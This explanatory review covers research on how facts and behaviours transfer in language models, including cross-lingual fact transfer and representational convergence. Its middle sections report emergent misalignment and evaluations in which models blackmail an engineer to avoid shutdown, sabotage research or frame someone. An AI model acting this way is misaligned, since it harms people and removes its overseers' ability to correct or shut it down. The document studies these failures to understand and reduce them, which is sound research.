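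Some of what looks like missing knowledge is difficulty with reading. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave models the text containing the answer, so they did not have to rely on stored knowledge. An average gap of 0.078 between languages remained, and all five models showed a gap. It was smaller for texts that the models might have memorised. Failed answers were usually incomplete rather than unrelated to the text.

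*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of regional knowledge, asks each question in both the original language and English. If a model fails in both, it probably doesn't know the fact. If it succeeds in only one, it more likely has trouble accessing the fact in the other language, though a bad translation of the question would have the same effect.

Repeated sampling can also help separate the causes of cross-lingual gaps. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) points out that a model which lacks access to a fact, or misunderstands the question, should favour particular wrong answers, while a model that is only less confident should scatter its answers around the right one. If we ask the same question in Hindi 100 times and 60 answers name the same wrong city while 10 name the right one, the model probably can't access the fact. If 40 answers name the right city and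 the other 60 are spread over a dozen others, the most common answer is still correct, and the model has the fact but gives it inconsistently.

### Removing a fact from the second language

None of these tests shows whether a model carried a fact over from one language to another, because nobody knows exactly what text it was trained on in each. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled what the Persian text contained. They took an existing model with 572 million parameters, trained on English text and code, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Beforehand, they removed information from the Persian text about the subjects of 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. In the strictest version, they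 deleted every sentence that mentioned Einstein. If the model could still give his place of death in Persian, it had either carried the fact over from English or guessed.

The researchers made guessing harder by having the model choose between the right answer and four similar ones. For the birthplace of an Iranian, the wrong options were other large Iranian cities. With randomly chosen options, a model can often answer correctly just by matching an Iranian name to an Iranian city, and they found that this made transfer look far more successful than it was.

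Under the strictest conditions, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about globally famous subjects transferred best. Transfer was close to chance level for facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in the English text, except for the few subjects that English text mentions often. Deleting only the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton left enough clues for the model to learn the fact connecting them directly from Persian text. Researchers who don't remove anything from the training text could therefore easily mistake direct learning for transfer.

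The strictest version may also make transfer look worse than it is. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script has little but the spelling to tell it whom the name refers to. It could have one representation of Einstein that serves both languages and still be unable to reach it from the Persian name. (The researchers also trained a model on text in which neutral sentences kept the names, but a neutral sentence doesn't say who Einstein was either.)

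These results are hard to compare with those from Claude. Oji and colleagues' model is tiny by today's standards, and it was trained on Persian after English, whereas commercial models are usually trained on many languages together. Training order also mattered in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, where models used facts much better when the questions were mixed in with the text from the start. The safest reading is that large models use the same mechanisms to handle concepts across languages, but that a particular fact transfers from one language to another only if it appeared often in training and the model learned to connect the names.

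### From insecure code to a toxic persona

The effects of finetuning can carry over much further when the training concerns behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and found it in many other settings. They finetuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Finetuning on good advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment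 than absurd advice.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is just a number and gives the model much less information than thousands of written examples do, so they take this result as a hint that the training used something the model already had. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a character such as a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

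The researchers looked for that character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after the harmful finetuning and steered the model along each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment in both directions. The strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

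The proposed mechanism is that the model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Finetuning on insecure code would then strengthen an existing malicious character, because that is an easy way to make such code more likely. The same character also has views on money, power and humanity, so the model's answers on those topics would change too. This resembles the suggestion that Gemma's answers flip when a conversation changes the kind of speaker the model predicts, except that finetuning changes the weights, so the effect lasts across conversations.

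Emergent misalignment is the case of transfer between tasks with the best evidence that a shared representation is the cause, because changing the representation changed the models' behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and could return misaligned models to near their original rate of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

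A single persona doesn't explain everything, though. Wang and colleagues found that each kind of bad training data produced its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful finetuning both favours a bad character and damages the model's handling of characters in general. The study tested this by having models fill in questionnaires while playing a range of people.

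Retraining that corrects misalignment also transfers across tasks. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of a model finetuned on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained only on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The original finetuning therefore seems to have taught a narrow habit as well as strengthening the broad persona, and the health advice mostly undid the persona.

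We can learn little about factual beliefs from this research. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. A model finetuned on false claims about cars might have come to believe them, or it might know they are false and answer as someone who gives bad advice would. The second explanation is more plausible, because false beliefs about cars alone would not explain why the model also recommends robbing a bank.

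### Teaching a model why

Developers would like good conduct to spread as readily as bad conduct did in these experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes it spread, using fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically. Depending on the situation, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

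| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

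The examples in the last row are the least like the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the test. The model trained on them also did best in the overall misbehaviour category of a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of conduct. Training on test-like situations had lowered the test score but did little to improve the audit results.

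Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone. In their experiments, much depended on the quality of the answers. A model rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting point. The rewriting probably improved more than the stated reasons, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the reasons.

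Training a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also reduced its rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The trained models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Good conduct seems to belong partly to a character that the model doesn't always play.

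Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical finetuning. The models ended up with different values, so the documents must have changed what they learned from the finetuning. Jose and Stastny's documents praising reward hacking did not guide later learning in this way, perhaps because they had to override an association the model already had.

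In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed a model's whole manner, while training on 10,000 examples of Claude refusing to misbehave had little effect. One likely reason is that the refusals were Claude's own answers, so they were already probable and training on them changed little. Insecure code, however, was improbable for a helpful assistant and much more probable for a malicious one.

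Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work. They measured behaviour and did not look for a feature that carries the effect from advice to action. A shared representation of ethical character would explain the results, but so might many separate habits that the varied training examples happened to cover. Like the work on personas, these studies concern values and dispositions. They don't show that a fact learned in one kind of task will be available in another. Models often fail at tasks that require two facts in succession, even when they can state each fact separately.

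### Do different models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that separately trained models are converging on one best way to represent the world, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model learns from images and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), images and text are both projections of the same underlying reality, so better models of either should end up with a similar structure.

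Researchers test whether two models represent concepts similarly by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs. For example, they might check whether both models place six cities in the same order along a line. They can't compare activations number by number, because each model has its own axes.

| | Paris | Lyon | Berlin | Hamburg | Tokyo | Osaka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
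| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, asks how often an input has the same closest neighbours in both models. Here the nearest city to Paris is Lyon in both, the nearest to Berlin is Hamburg, and so on, which gives a perfect score of 1. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. In its simplest form it is

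‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two models' activations, one row per input, after subtracting the averages, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With one dimension per model, this is just the squared correlation between the two rows of the table, which comes to 0.25. The models agree completely about which cities are close to each other and hardly at all about how France, Germany and Japan are arranged.

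Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that some of the apparent convergence comes from the method of measurement. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Models with 30 and 40 layers have 1,200 such pairs, and the best of 1,200 scores will be fairly high by luck. Larger models tend to have more layers, so scores can rise with size even if the models are no more alike. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which inputs correspond, to measure the scores that chance alone would produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, the rise of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the rise in shared neighbours remained. This means that the representations of larger models were more alike in which inputs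 were neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying this correction to the best score over many layers can remove a real trend in CKA along with the false one. They conclude that it remains an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. They also note that shared neighbours are among the weakest forms of agreement, whereas the original hypothesis is a claim about one of the strongest.

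*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found the agreement mostly in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. It was strongest on hard problems, which the models tended to get wrong. Networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for probes. The study concludes that the agreement remaining after training comes from shared architecture and text statistics, not from a common model of reality.

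The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Two random networks are similar because neither rearranges its inputs much. Training makes networks rearrange their inputs more, which lowers the similarity score, but the trained networks could still share some learned structure that the random ones lack. Comparing trained networks with random ones would help show how much they share.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says it is still unsettled what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the measured agreement may partly be spurious correlation, and asks for a test of how representations contribute to the working of the whole system.

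Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. It shows that representations look alike, but not that one model could use another's. Model stitching, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes as a rigorous test of interchangeability, tests this more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a simple trained layer between them, and check whether the combination still works. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) moved activations between language models, with results that depended on the models' architecture. Concepts from the same topic clustered together robustly in three of the four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one.

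Synonyms clustered less well than related topics, which should not have happened if the models were alike because they shared meanings. The study suggests that, for most of these models, the similarity comes from which words tend to appear together in the training text. Models trained on much the same web pages would then share widespread mistakes as readily as facts, so finding the same representation in two of them would not make it more likely to be true.
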